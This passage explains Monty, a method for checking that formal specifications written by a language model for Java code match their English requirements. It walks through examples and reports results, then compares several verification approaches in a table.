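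*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, July 2026) presents Monty, which combines translating back with running the code. One of its examples is a Java method that inserts an element into a list at a given position, called the index. The English requirement is that after an insertion at a valid index, the new element should be there. A model writes several formal versions of this requirement, and Monty scores each one by translating it back into English and checking whether every clause in one English text has a counterpart in the other.

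One of the candidates required the index to be less than the length of the list. A list of three elements has positions 0, 1 and 2, but inserting a new element at position 3, the end, is also valid. The back-translation included the words "less than the list size", the judge detected the difference, and the candidate scored 0.525 out of 1. Monty discards any candidate that scores below 0.6.

Another candidate had a perfect score but was still faulty. It compared the two elements in a way that crashes if the inserted element is null, Java's value for "no object". Its English description, that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", was correct but didn't reveal the fault, because the word "equals" doesn't distinguish this comparison from one that handles null. Monty found the fault by evaluating the candidate on generated inputs.

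If Monty ran the code and kept only the formal versions that the code satisfies, a bug would lead it to reject the correct specification and choose one that permits the bug. Monty therefore keeps both the best version that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates. If both are plausible, Monty finds a case on which they differ and asks the programmer about it, much as TiCoder does. In the experiments, a program with access to the right answer stood in for the programmer, so the results apply to a user who never makes a mistake.

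The tests covered 541 assertions from 22 Java classes. With a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of Monty's answers that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set and from 64% to 85% on another. Monty still found a high proportion of the correct specifications, so it did not achieve this by refusing to answer most of the time. The gains were smaller with larger models, which make fewer mistakes to begin with.

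The methods differ in where the specification comes from and in what they leave unproved:

| Method | Where the specification comes from | What one then knows | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-crash proofs | Existing fuzz tests | No input within the limits crashes the compiled program | Whether its results are right |
| Round trip (lean-zip) | What compression is for | Decompression restores the original | Size, format, and files from elsewhere |
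| AlphaProof Code | Definitions from cryptography, with human guidance | The compiled code has the stated security properties | Whether the 26,000 trusted lines are right; group chats, apps and side channels |
| 3DGen | An internet standard | The parser matches the formal description | Whether the description matches the standard |
| Astrogator | A query that the user confirms | A verified program does what the query requires | Anything the user wanted but the query omits |
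| TiCoder | The user's answers | The program is right on the approved examples | Other inputs, and misreadings that all candidates share |
| Clover, claimcheck and Monty | The English text | The formal and English versions probably agree | Whether the English matches the intent |
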